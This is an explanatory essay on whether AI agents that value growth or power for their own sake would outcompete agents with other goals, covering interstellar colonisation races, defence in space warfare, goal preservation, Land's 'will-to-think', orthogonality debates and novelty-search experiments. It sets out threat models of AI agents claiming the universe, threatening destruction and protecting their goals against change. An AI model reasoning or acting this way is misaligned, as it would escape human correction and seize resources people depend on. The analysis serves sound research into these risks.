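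Impatience could be a disadvantage in space. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, it is worth delaying the launch by a year to gain about one part in a billion in speed. If a grower launched its probes as soon as it could, a more patient rival's probes might therefore overtake them.

Growth must also end at some point, or the paperclip maker would put off making paperclips for ever. In our universe it probably would end, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away and a civilisation that starts here can reach only some of them. Once all of those have been claimed, there is little reason to keep saving.

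Christiano admits that human organisations that value expansion for its own sake seem to expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. This is a casual observation, made without data, but it suggests that valuing growth for its own sake is an advantage. He attributes the pattern to poor planning and the need to hire new staff, who bring their own values. He hopes it will disappear if people manage to build organisations or machines that can expand purely because it is useful.

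One reader doubted that the first such machines would be efficient enough to survive against rivals with other designs. Christiano replied that a rival unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. This isn't very reassuring, because one such act would be enough.

### A race in which the first to arrive keeps the territory

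An agent that is slower than its rivals can't make up for it by being patient. A probe that will eventually make paperclips has to carry instructions for making them, which a grower's probe can leave out. But both probes must carry an AI, star maps, and designs for factories and more probes, so the extra instructions would add almost nothing to the weight. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after travelling ten billion light years.

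A difference of 1%, like the one in Carlsmith's example, would matter far more. Suppose the slower side starts at a point S and the faster side at F, a distance D away. The faster side travels k times as fast, both leave at the same moment, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. The slower side then gets every point that is more than k times as far from F as it is from S. These points form a ball with radius

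kD / (k² − 1).

If k is 1.01, the radius is about 50D. The slower side can expand about 100D in the direction away from its rival, but only 0.5D towards it. The faster side gets everything outside the ball, however large the universe is.

Whether 50D is a lot of space depends on how much either side could ever reach. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years, even for a probe travelling at the speed of light. If resources are spread evenly through that volume, the slower side's share works out as follows:

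| Distance between starting points | Difference in speed | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Nothing |
| 10 light years | 1% | Less than a billionth of a trillionth |
| 10 light years | One part in a trillion | Just under half |
| 300 million light years | 1% | About 31% |

The calculation leaves out combat and treats space as static, except that cosmic expansion sets the outer limit. It also assumes that neither side has to stop to refuel or build new probes.

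Even so, it shows that a grower would be most dangerous if it started nearby. A grower that was 1% faster than the paperclip maker would leave it with almost nothing if both came from the same planet, but could leave it with a large territory if the grower began hundreds of millions of light years away. Carlsmith guesses that there are no aliens within reach, because life may be very rare. If he is right, any growers we have to worry about will come from our own civilisation.

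However, a 1% advantage may be impossible. If the paperclip maker's probes travel at 99.5% of the speed of light, no rival can be more than about half a percent faster. The practical speed limit may be lower still, because at such speeds dust grains explode on impact with a probe and interstellar gas acts as a beam of radiation. Sandberg says that once both sides reach the limit, neither has an advantage, and the winner may be whoever is lucky enough not to lose a probe on the way.

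Below that limit, the richer side has the advantage. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place with different amounts of resources. The richer group sends the same probes to the same destinations as the poorer group, but uses its extra energy to make them faster, so it reaches every one first. The poorer group could respond by sending fewer, faster probes to the most desirable places. If the richer group finds out, it can do the same and still get there first. A paperclip maker that started much richer than the grower could therefore match its speed while burning a much smaller fraction of its resources.

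A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that a race to send out probes would penalise people who want to reflect first. Suppose two civilisations ten light years apart can both travel at almost the speed of light. If one waits a year before launching, it will reach only about 45% of distant space first, instead of half. If it waits ten years, the other will reach all of it first. A rival on the same planet would lose all of it by waiting even a year, unless waiting gave it faster probes.

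The economist Robin Hanson describes what might happen if such a race continued for many generations. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who settle at a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumes that colonists vary in what they want, that no central authority controls them, and that whoever lands first keeps the star. Colonies at the leading edge choose how far to send their seeds (x) and how long each generation takes (T). Over many generations, competition selects for those that

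maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1,

where G is the average number of seeds from each colony that survive to reach the next star.

If colonies could keep up with the frontier and still produce more than one surviving seed each, some could give up a little of that growth for more speed. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until each colony produces just one successor on average and has no growth left to trade for speed. Colonies that use any resources for another purpose therefore fall behind the frontier.

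The grower need not win completely, because Hanson's model selects for what colonists do rather than what they value. A paperclip maker can act just as the grower does while it is at the frontier, then start making paperclips once it has fallen too far behind to catch up. Hanson's colonists also move too quickly to use everything they pass. His model allows for large regions behind the frontier with few colonists and plenty of unused resources, so a slower agent could do quite well there.

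### Keeping what one has claimed

The paperclip maker can't safely start making paperclips if the grower can come back and take them. How much it needs to keep for defence depends on whether space warfare is defence-dominant, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with little effort. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that space warfare is defence-dominant, at least in most respects. The reader expected, roughly, that power-maximising agents would ruin the future if attackers have the advantage and do little damage otherwise, so letting them compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

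Both numbers are one person's guesses. When others asked for reasons, the reader pointed out that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an attacker would have to use much more than a defender. The reader also mentioned a possible exception, which is that the most efficient large structures might be too big to dodge incoming fire, so defenders would have to use less efficient ones.

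Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay that gives another reason to favour the defender. Invading ships have to slow down when they arrive, and they can't count on finding equipment there to help. They must therefore carry fuel for braking, plus more fuel to get that fuel up to speed. According to Sandberg's figures, even a perfect rocket would have to weigh about 20 times as much as its cargo to stop it from 99.5% of the speed of light.

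Wrecking a distant galaxy takes fewer resources than conquering it, because missiles don't need to stop when they arrive. This might not matter to a paperclip maker, which has no use for a ruined galaxy. An agent that values growth for its own sake might still find the attack worthwhile if the galaxy's defender was in its way.

Sandberg's reason for expecting defenders to keep their territory also works less well against the grower. A civilisation that could turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its resources rather than let an invader have them. The invader would have spent resources on the journey and gained nothing, so it would do better to stay at home. Sandberg notes that this holds only if the invader wants the resources. If the grower wants galaxies to burn and doesn't care who burns them, carrying out the threat would give it what it wants. The threat would still deter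 a grower that wanted to consume them itself.

Defence dominance also doesn't help a slow agent win the race. If territory is easy to hold, the side that arrives first keeps it permanently, as in the calculation above. The paperclip maker might take some of it back later if territory is hard to hold, but it would have to keep spending resources on weapons. The 80% estimate is therefore reassuring about what happens after the universe has been divided up, but much less informative about how it will be divided.

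An agent might also cause destruction on a scale that no ordinary defence could prevent. The same reader put the chance that advanced agents could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%. In this hypothetical process, space collapses into a more stable state, and the collapse spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. The reader counted this separately from defence dominance because destroying space gains nobody any resources. The ability to trigger vacuum decay would give great power to anyone willing to threaten it, whether or not they valued growth.

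### How much the example proves

When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was a little "cheat-sy". He could have chosen a rival with any possible value system, and he picked one that wants exactly what everyone else would hope to agree not to do. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over ours. He saw this as a reason for hope, because whatever process produces our actual competitors may never produce the rival he chose.

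Some other advantages he lists also depend on the choice of rival. An agent willing to lie and steal may beat one that isn't, but an agent with bad values could have scruples too. An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can avoid the effort of controlling them, but many paperclip makers might not care either.

He also doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness. Whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. There may also be loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The grower might win a race across empty space and then lose a war against a neighbour that had saved its resources, so one victory wouldn't prove that it was the better competitor overall.

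Another listener pointed out that no agent today is a full power-maximiser, and that the first agents to value power for its own sake will probably do so only partly. Carlsmith thought selection would still push towards full power-maximisers, because agents that came to value useful things for their own sake might compete slightly better. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism is already heading towards the pursuit of power for its own sake. But selection favours valuing power for its own sake only if doing so makes an agent more effective, and it gives no advantage over a patient planner that reinvests everything.

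### Preventing the contest

If coordination can't deal with growers, other agents may have to stop anyone from creating them, or keep them from becoming strong enough to matter. Carlsmith suggests this could involve limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress or military power. He finds the idea frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

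A government strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny. It could also behave like a monopoly and crush newcomers because they were new, which would end learning and experiment. The limits might not work, since the government would have to anticipate every place where competition could restart, including within itself. If alien growers exist, a civilisation that had held back its own growth would struggle to resist them.

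Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise argues that the kinds of colonist who prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Once probes have left, it may be too late to coordinate. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk noted that easy defence would protect a cruel regime in another star system as effectively as a peaceful one, so nobody could fight a just war to end the cruel regime.

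Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves power-maximising agents. He isn't certain that a world of growers would be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. But he thinks the chance of a very bad outcome is high enough that we shouldn't just leave the outcome to competition.

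## Whether intelligent agents keep their final goals

A patient paperclip maker can keep pace with the grower by putting off making paperclips until the end, but this works only if it still wants paperclips by then. It will have learned a great deal, redesigned itself and made many copies of itself, and any of these might change what it wants. If that happened, strategy-stealing would fail even though the paperclip maker got its full share of the universe, because it would no longer care about using that share for paperclips.

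Some writers think any agent that became intelligent enough would give up its final goals and want more intelligence instead.

### Land's case that means become ends

Nick Land argued for this view in the 2010s on his blog, Xenosystems. Omohundro had treated self-preservation, efficiency and resources as means to an AI's other goals. Land claims that they are the only real purposes an agent can have, and that every final goal found in nature is an instrumental goal that grew out of proportion. In his view, intelligence ranks above the rest because it helps with all of them, so an AI that works on its own intelligence should beat one that serves a goal given to it from outside.

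People often object that an AI with no other purposes would be a disaster for humanity. Land fairly answers that this wouldn't make him wrong.

But his claim about where goals come from doesn't show that they won't last. Suppose the pleasure people take in music began as a way of holding groups together. A composer who learns this has no particular reason to stop composing. An AI's designers could also give it a goal that was never useful to it.

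Land sees signs in biology that it is very hard to keep a powerful mind working for someone else's purpose. Evolution failed to make humans care about spreading their genes, and large, independent brains do not appear in the fossil record until a few million years ago. One reader suggested instead that large brains appeared late because they use a lot of energy. The benefits of a bigger brain may not have outweighed its energy use until a species was social enough for its members to learn from each other.

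The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a more specific way for a means to become an end, which they call intrinsification. If getting something useful leads to reward often enough, an agent may come to want it for its own sake, as some people do with money. If a developer trains the paperclip maker by rewarding it for finished paperclips, every successful run also involves getting steel. The training strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward, and wanting steel leads to reward about as reliably as wanting paperclips. Unless the developer includes cases where steel is useless, the training doesn't favor one desire over the other.

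Intrinsification, in which an agent comes to value its instrumental goals for their own sake, could turn a paperclip maker into an agent that values growth itself, or into one that wants both paperclips and steel. This is most plausible while an agent's motives are still forming. A planner whose goals had already formed could foresee the change if it understood the process, and would have a reason to prevent it.

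### The pill that makes you smarter

An agent judges a change to its goal by its current goal, which is why Omohundro's chess robot didn't want to start enjoying checkers. AI safety researchers often illustrate the point with Gandhi and a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some of them if he took it.

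Land thinks this example is too easy, and proposes a different pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent. It might also change his values, perhaps radically, and he can't work out how without the intelligence the pill would give him. Land argues that Gandhi should take it unless we trust something more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think". He considers refusal self-defeating, because Gandhi would be using his intelligence to decide against having more of it. He also expects people who take the pill to beat people who refuse it.

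Wei Dai objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to disturb his values. He could also postpone the decision about the pill while he tries to work out what it means to preserve a value, or which methods of thinking lead to correct conclusions in philosophy.

Jessica Taylor replied that the slow route changes people too, since anyone who thinks about ethics for long enough will in practice end up with different values. Dai wasn't convinced, because some people think hard about the foundations of ethics, decide that there are no moral facts, and keep the values they already had. He thought these people were overconfident, but took their existence as a sign that nobody yet knows where correct thinking about ethics leads.

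Gandhi is also an imperfect analogy for the paperclip maker. He wants to do the right thing but may not be sure what it is, so he has a reason to welcome some changes of mind. The paperclip maker has no such doubts, and it would count a new goal as a loss, however wise, because fewer paperclips would be made.

It might take the pill all the same. Suppose an upgrade would multiply the number of paperclips it could eventually make by m, and the chance that it would still want to make them is p. If it would make none after losing the goal, the upgrade is worth taking when

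p × m > 1.

If p, the chance that an upgrade preserves its goal, is 90%, the paperclip maker should refuse any upgrade that improves its prospects by less than about 11%. Suppose it has a rival, the drifter, that doesn't care whether its goals change and so accepts every upgrade. If the two start out equally capable and are offered ten upgrades of 10% each, the paperclip maker will refuse them all and the drifter will end up about 2.6 times as capable.

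If each upgrade doubles its prospects instead, the paperclip maker should accept all ten. It ends up about a thousand times as capable, with a 35% chance of still wanting paperclips. Most agents that took this gamble to serve their goal would lose the goal. So a planner has a real reason to protect its goal, but doing so can mean giving up capability, and Land is right that competition can make that sacrifice more damaging. Dai's suggestion amounts to looking for upgrades with a higher p, which helps if there is time to look.

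### The argument from selection pressure

A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate happens, turns Land's view into a claim about competition. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that strange minds are possible, including a brilliant paperclip maximiser. But lumpenspace rejects the expectation that an AI which reflects on itself and keeps improving will keep a simple goal it happened to pick up in training, writing that intelligence "is not a neutral engine you can just bolt onto an arbitrary payload".

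The proposed mechanism is Darwinian competition among agents that arise and improve themselves in complicated environments. Agents whose goals directly favour intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world better should, on average, beat agents whose goals don't. This does not imply that the winners will be kind to humans.

On this account, the paperclip maker is handicapped by the work of keeping its goal. The ordinary idea of a paperclip is clear enough for everyday use, but an AI that understands matter far better than we do will meet harder cases, such as a loop of wire a few atoms across, or a magnetic field that holds sheets of paper together. Every time its understanding of the world changes, it has to translate the old idea into new terms. It must also go on caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident, and reject changes to itself that would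 make its motives more adaptable. A rival without these burdens might outcompete it if the two were otherwise closely matched.

Lumpenspace also lists learning enough science and strategy to win, and fending off competitors, but the grower has to do both too.

Another post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that producing useless paperclips is itself a handicap, so an AI without that overhead would become better at existing and displace the rest. But a patient planner avoids the overhead by putting off the paperclips. The post also compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which some small disturbance will eventually knock over. Unlike a pencil, though, the paperclip maker would act to stay balanced. It could keep its goal for quite a while by correcting each small shift, so what matters is how much effort the corrections take.

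Critics on LessWrong objected that lumpenspace was attacking a view nobody holds, since the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also gives a strong form, in which an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. In its example, an alien credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and an AI that simply wanted paperclips could reason in the same way. One critic pointed out that the thesis concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. It doesn't imply that competition will produce every goal equally often, a claim the critic considered obviously false.

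*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that discussions of AI risk slide from claiming that any combination of intelligence and motives is possible to claiming that we should expect almost no relationship between them. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the orthogonality thesis meant that there was little or no relationship. The strategy-stealing argument needs more than the possibility claim, because a stable paperclip maker that could exist but would never survive competition would do little to support it.

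In a weaker argument from the post, Lumpenspace finds it contradictory that an AI could be clever enough to defeat everyone else and still fail to notice that its goal was a by-product of training. A commenter replied that the AI would notice and wouldn't care, just as the commenter knew that human values were by-products of evolution and still held them. The selection argument explains why agents with such goals might lose, but not why they would change those goals.

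Another reader doubted that selection favours intelligence, since ants do extremely well by fitting their surroundings. The reader suggested that small programs that copied themselves using few resources, mutated quickly and took tricks from one another might beat much more intelligent agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That seems right about ants, which evolve slowly, but it is less convincing about programs that adapt quickly. If the reader is right, the grower is as likely to be outcompeted as the paperclip maker, and the winner would look more like the hoarder.

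### Taylor's middle position

Taylor agrees with Land that intelligence changes goals, but she doesn't think it pushes them all in one direction. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with possible minds all over the graph. Land prefers a diagonal, along which more intelligent minds care more about intelligence. Taylor thinks the truth lies at an angle between the two, and calls her view the "obliqueness thesis".

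One of her reasons is that smarter agents should have more consistent preferences, because finding every inconsistency in a set of preferences, like the one that sends Omohundro's traveller in circles, takes a great deal of computation. This already connects intelligence to goals. Another reason is that an agent can only want what it can think about. A rabbit has no opinion on how to arrange the stars. If it became intelligent enough to form one, it would have to work it out, because its old desires wouldn't settle the question. But a perfectly consistent set of preferences can still be about anything, including paperclips, so she doesn't accept Land's diagonal either.

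She has practical doubts about fixed goals. She imagines a mind in which one component scores possible futures by a simple rule while the other components keep getting smarter. The smarter components might develop their own drives and find ways around the simple one, leaving its scores with little effect. She also finds it hard to see how a goal fixed by humans would win a contest among many agents. A system might instead settle its priorities over time and become steadily harder to exploit without starting from a fixed goal.

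None of this is a refutation, and Taylor doesn't claim it is. She sees no good reason to think a close approximation to a stable paperclip maximiser is impossible, and asks how anyone would defeat one that already existed. She is much less sure that anyone could build one, or that one is likely to appear.

Taylor also expects agents with very different goals to behave alike for a very long time. A paperclip maximiser and an AI devoted to human welfare would both want to turn much of the Earth into computing hardware, collect more of the Sun's energy and send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about what to do with it all afterwards, perhaps millions of years later. She calls that last stage "luxury consumerism".

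Selection would then have very little effect, because it acts on what agents do, and these agents would do the same things for millions of years. During that time, the paperclip maker would fall behind only if keeping its goal were itself a disadvantage.

### What it costs to keep a goal

The drifter is a better comparison than the grower, because the grower also has a goal to keep. The drifter uses no resources to make sure that it, or its copies, will go on wanting the same thing.

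Preserving a goal through copying alone should take few resources. An exact copy of a mind has the same goal as the original, and computers are good at making exact copies. Suppose a copying error changes any given bit once in a billion times. If the paperclip maker stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, it will get a given bit wrong about three times in a billion billion, provided the errors are independent. The drifter would want some similar protection, since random errors damage skills as well as goals.

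Learning is harder to protect against. To avoid translating its goal again with every new discovery, the paperclip maker could lock a sample paperclip and a careful description in a vault, and leave the difficult questions about atoms and magnetic fields until the end. But this only works if whoever is in charge by then still wants to open the vault. Lumpenspace argues that a highly capable agent can't keep its goal separate from the rest of its thinking in this way, and Taylor's description of clever components working around a simple one shows how the plan might fail.

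Redesign probably takes the most effort, because the paperclip maker must check that each new version still has the goal of making paperclips before handing over control. One reader of the post imagined an AI that was expert at every step of making paperclips but overestimated its ability to train other systems to pursue the goal. The reader thought current models already do something like this when they manage other AI agents badly.

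An agent that lets its goals drift also has losses, which the selection argument tends to leave out. If it never checks what its successors want, some of them will want to sit still, write poetry or shut themselves down. Competition will remove these successors, but only after the agent has spent resources building them. A paperclip maker that spends 1% of its returns on checking its successors' goals is at no disadvantage against a drifting agent that loses 1% of its returns to useless successors.

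A grower can notice a mistake in its goal more easily than a paperclip maker can. If the grower's idea of growth goes wrong, it grows more slowly, and either it spots the problem or a rival overtakes it. An error in the paperclip maker's idea of a paperclip has no effect until it starts making paperclips, so it can't rely on competition to correct the error and has to spend resources on deliberate checks. This seems the best reason to expect a disadvantage that affects paperclip makers and not growers, though it doesn't show how large that disadvantage would be.

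Even a small one could add up. Suppose that the paperclip maker and the drifter start with equal resources and earn 5% in each period, as in the earlier example, and that the drifter reinvests everything and loses nothing to useless successors. The paperclip maker's share of the total then depends on how much of its returns it spends on keeping its goal:

| Part of returns spent on keeping the goal | Share after 500 periods | Share after 5,000 periods |
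|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Less than a billionth |
| 1% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 44% |

A one-off loss of resources is much less serious. If the paperclip maker gave up a tenth of its starting resources to secure its goal permanently, it would hold about 47% of the total from then on. So the dispute depends less on whether keeping a goal uses up any resources than on whether the agent must keep giving them up in proportion to its size. Taylor's millions of years of similar behaviour are good for the paperclip maker if the loss happens only once, but very bad for it if the loss recurs.

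The disadvantage of keeping a fixed goal also matters only while there are rivals. A paperclip maker that got far enough ahead could stop anyone else from competing, and then keep its goal however much that held it back. Lumpenspace regards this as the main threat to the selection argument, but replies that the ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for dangers it couldn't fully predict, all of which takes intelligence. A commenter suggested that such a position might not be very hard to reach, since the largest organisations have controlled a growing share of Earth's resources over time. Lumpenspace replied that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds for a while and then stagnated or broke up.

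Empires are a doubtful comparison, because their rulers died and left power to people with ideas of their own. A machine that can copy itself exactly doesn't have that problem. Ruling also gives the paperclip maker a reason to stay intelligent, but it already had that reason and doesn't need to value intelligence for its own sake. Its descendants could still undo it if they began to want different things and competed with one another, because selection would then start again among them. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* predicts this split.

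### Evidence that would separate the views

Lumpenspace names several findings that would count against the selection argument. One would be that capable AI models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping their options open. The argument would also be weaker if agents that seek intelligence regularly lost to narrow, rigid ones in complex environments, or if reflection didn't tend to unsettle parochial goals in people or AI systems.

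These findings are useful, though one sympathetic reader had trouble making the argument concrete enough to bet on. The first finding is especially hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't pursue its literal training target may never have had that goal to lose. And if a model's goal does drift, it could drift anywhere, while Land's argument requires it to drift towards intelligence and power.

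Watching agents gather resources won't settle the matter either, because Taylor's argument predicts that nearly all capable agents will do so while it serves their goals. The useless-steel test would be more informative. Researchers could give a population of agents an arbitrary goal, let them learn, copy and redesign themselves over many generations, and then make further resources useless for that goal. Only agents that had come to value resources for their own sake would keep gathering them. Running the experiment with and without competition would show whether selection was responsible, or whether something like intrinsification had changed the agents before they had any rivals.

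To measure directly how much preserving goals slows growth, the researchers would need a second population that was free to drift. They would give both populations the same initial abilities and resources, then compare how fast they grew, including the effects of resources spent on checks in the first population and on useless successors in the second. The size of the gap in a small experiment would matter less than whether it narrowed as the agents became more capable. Better planners might find more efficient ways to check their successors, but those successors would also be more complicated.

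## Whether planning can replace drives

In the contests so far, the paperclip maker could always work out what would serve its goal. It fell behind only when it was unwilling to do what the grower did or had to spend resources on preserving its goal. The hoarder poses a different threat because it takes whatever steel it comes across without thinking. If thinking is slow or unreliable, the hoarder may end up with more steel than an agent that thinks first.

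### The case against thinking ahead

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description can still take extensive computation to predict. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has worked out how a perfect game would go. Because this computation takes time, the hoarder may take a bar of steel while the paperclip maker is still calculating whether it is worth picking up.

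Forecasts are also often wrong, and the errors add up. If each step of a forecast has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step forecast has about a 36% chance of being right throughout.

An accurate forecast doesn't help a planner if it stops before the reward arrives. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper about AI agents built on language models, proves this with an environment in which the agent chooses between a good path and a decoy at each junction. Neither path gives any reward for k steps, and on the next step only the good path does. An agent that looks k steps ahead can't tell them apart. In the proof it picks the decoy every time and gets no reward, while the best plan collects every reward. If the agent tossed a coin at each junction, it would collect about half of them. An agent that liked the good path would collect them all without looking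 ahead, but one that liked the decoy would do as badly as the planner.

The case for drives is strongest for behaviour that is useful on average, but for reasons that are hard to foresee on any particular occasion. Most unfamiliar roads lead nowhere useful, most spare parts are never used, and most favours go unreturned. An agent that has to derive each of these acts from a distant goal will often miss the connection and not act, whereas one with an intrinsic drive to explore, hoard or cooperate will act anyway, and may do better without knowing why.

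### Searching for novelty

Ivan Vendrov took this argument further than most by asking whether instrumental convergence might be false, because consistent agents that protect their goals would reliably lose to inconsistent processes that search for novelty. He drew his evidence from the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that ambitious objectives tend to mislead a search, because the stepping stones to a goal often look nothing like it. Humans descend from flatworms, for example, but nobody trying to breed a human would have started by choosing the best flatworm.

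In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe their alternative, novelty search, and test it on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, using six sensors that measure distance to the walls and four that show the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm starts with simple networks, copies the highest scorers with random changes, and gradually adds connections.

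In the objective-led version, a robot scores more the closer it is to the exit when time runs out. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere unusual. The score of a robot that finishes at x is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k,

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing positions of other robots. These include both the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. A robot that ends up in a crowded corner gets a low score, and one that reaches an empty part of the maze gets a high score.

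The harder of the two mazes has dead ends that come close to the exit. A robot that drives into one scores well for closeness, but its descendants would have to score worse for a while before they could get out. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with a third method that chose parents at random:

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
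| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, aiming for the exit was no better than choosing at random. On the medium maze, it worked every time but required testing about three times as many robots as novelty search.

Novelty search's success depended on the maze's outer walls. When the researchers removed two of them, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the objective-led search, a statistically insignificant difference. Robots could then finish somewhere new by driving into empty space at a slightly different angle, whereas in the closed maze they had to get better at steering around walls to keep finding new places.

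The researchers also chose to measure novelty by a robot's finishing position, which is closely related to the task. When they compared robots only by their distance from the exit, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

Lehman and Stanley later tried 360 randomly generated mazes, using evolved computer programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either alternative. They call it "no panacea", however, and none of the methods could reliably solve many mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps.

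Nothing in novelty search keeps it at the exit once it gets there, either. The experimenters checked whether each robot had solved the maze and stopped the search when one had. Without that check, the search would have treated the exit as one more place to finish and gone on looking for new ones. In a contest for steel, an agent that wanted only novelty might find the richest mine first and then abandon it to a competitor.

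### A planner's reasons to explore

Vendrov's critics replied that the losing search in these experiments couldn't plan. It favoured whichever robots were closest to the exit at the time, whereas a planner could work out that a robot in a dead end has to move away from the exit for a while to get out. The experiments therefore compare curiosity with a short-sighted search, not with a planner like the paperclip maker.

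A planner may also explore because of what it expects to learn. Suppose the paperclip maker has a mine that yields 10 tonnes of steel a year. A nearby hill has one chance in ten of yielding 30 tonnes a year, and otherwise yields nothing. Trying the hill for a year loses 7 tonnes on average, because the paperclip maker gives up 10 and can expect only 3. But if the hill turns out to be rich, it gains an extra 20 tonnes in every later year. With n years left after the trial, exploring is worthwhile if

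0.1 × 20 × n > 7,

which is true if at least four years remain. A curious agent would make the same choice early on, but it would also dig up the hill in the final year, when the information was no longer any use.

The critics added that an agent can want novelty without being inconsistent. They also argued that a proof that inconsistent searches work better would give a planner a reason to run one, which extends the strategy-stealing argument to search methods.

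Vendrov thought the reply assumed too much. If these searches really are better, a planner that relied on them might not stay in control, and he expected it to become part of the search instead. He also doubted that an agent with limited computing power should spend much of it on removing inconsistencies. Living things from bacteria to humans have done well even though they are easy to exploit in theory.

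Vendrov's main critic conceded that the standard mathematics of rational choice handles limited computation badly. He suggested looking for a good search method, judged on speed as well as results, and then using it many times. Vendrov asked what would follow if searching for novelty were also the best way to find such methods. Nobody has tested whether it is, and the maze results can't answer the question.

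The reply requires the paperclip maker to know the odds, the yields and the number of years left, as it did in the calculation about the hill. With 20 hills, there are more than a million possible combinations of rich and barren ones. If a discovery in one hill changes the odds for the others, the best order in which to explore them becomes very hard to find, whereas a curious agent can start digging without working it out.

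An agent that wants information for its own sake won't necessarily look for it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can inspect an alarm or just watch it. Inspecting yields more information over any finite period, but both methods yield the same total of two bits over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about the eventual total would have no reason to inspect, so a drive to explore works best in an agent that slightly prefers to get information sooner.

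### Choosing a drive for a limited agent

Suppose a designer cares only about results. Would it make sense to build an agent that wants something else? Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a problem of optimisation, which three of them later called the optimal reward problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers normally reward it for exactly what they want. Singh and colleagues keep the two apart. The designer has a measure of success, F, such as the number of meals the agent eats in its lifetime, and looks for the internal reward

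R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from the reward R, and E is the average over the environments it might live in. The designer's measure is one of the rewards to choose from, so the best reward does at least as well as that measure.

Singh and colleagues then looked for a case in which another reward does better. Their simulated agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. To get food, it has to open a closed box and eat in the next step, before the food escapes. Open boxes close again after about ten steps on average. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain no food for the first half.

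The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded the agent for eating and, to a lesser extent, for opening boxes. With this reward, the agent played with the empty boxes, learned where they were, and was ready when food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. An agent with the best reward based on food alone mostly waited beside one box until it closed again. But the drive to open boxes had to be the right strength. Some other rewards made the agent open boxes even more often, and it then didn't take the time to eat.

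This agent doesn't plan. It learns to repeat actions that have led to reward in the past. A planner that expected food to arrive later could have practised with the boxes for that reason, without a drive to do so. The experiment therefore shows that a drive can help an agent that doesn't forecast, but not how much forecasting would make the drive unnecessary.

### How the benefit changes with planning depth

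Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by giving a planner different amounts of foresight. A simulated bird hunts for worms on a three-by-three grid, divided by walls into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm and learns how its own moves work, but it can plan only d steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, all directions look equally good and the bird moves at random.

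The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The researchers let the bird's own reward include a taste for variety:

R = βₑ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β꜀ × (1 − 1/c),

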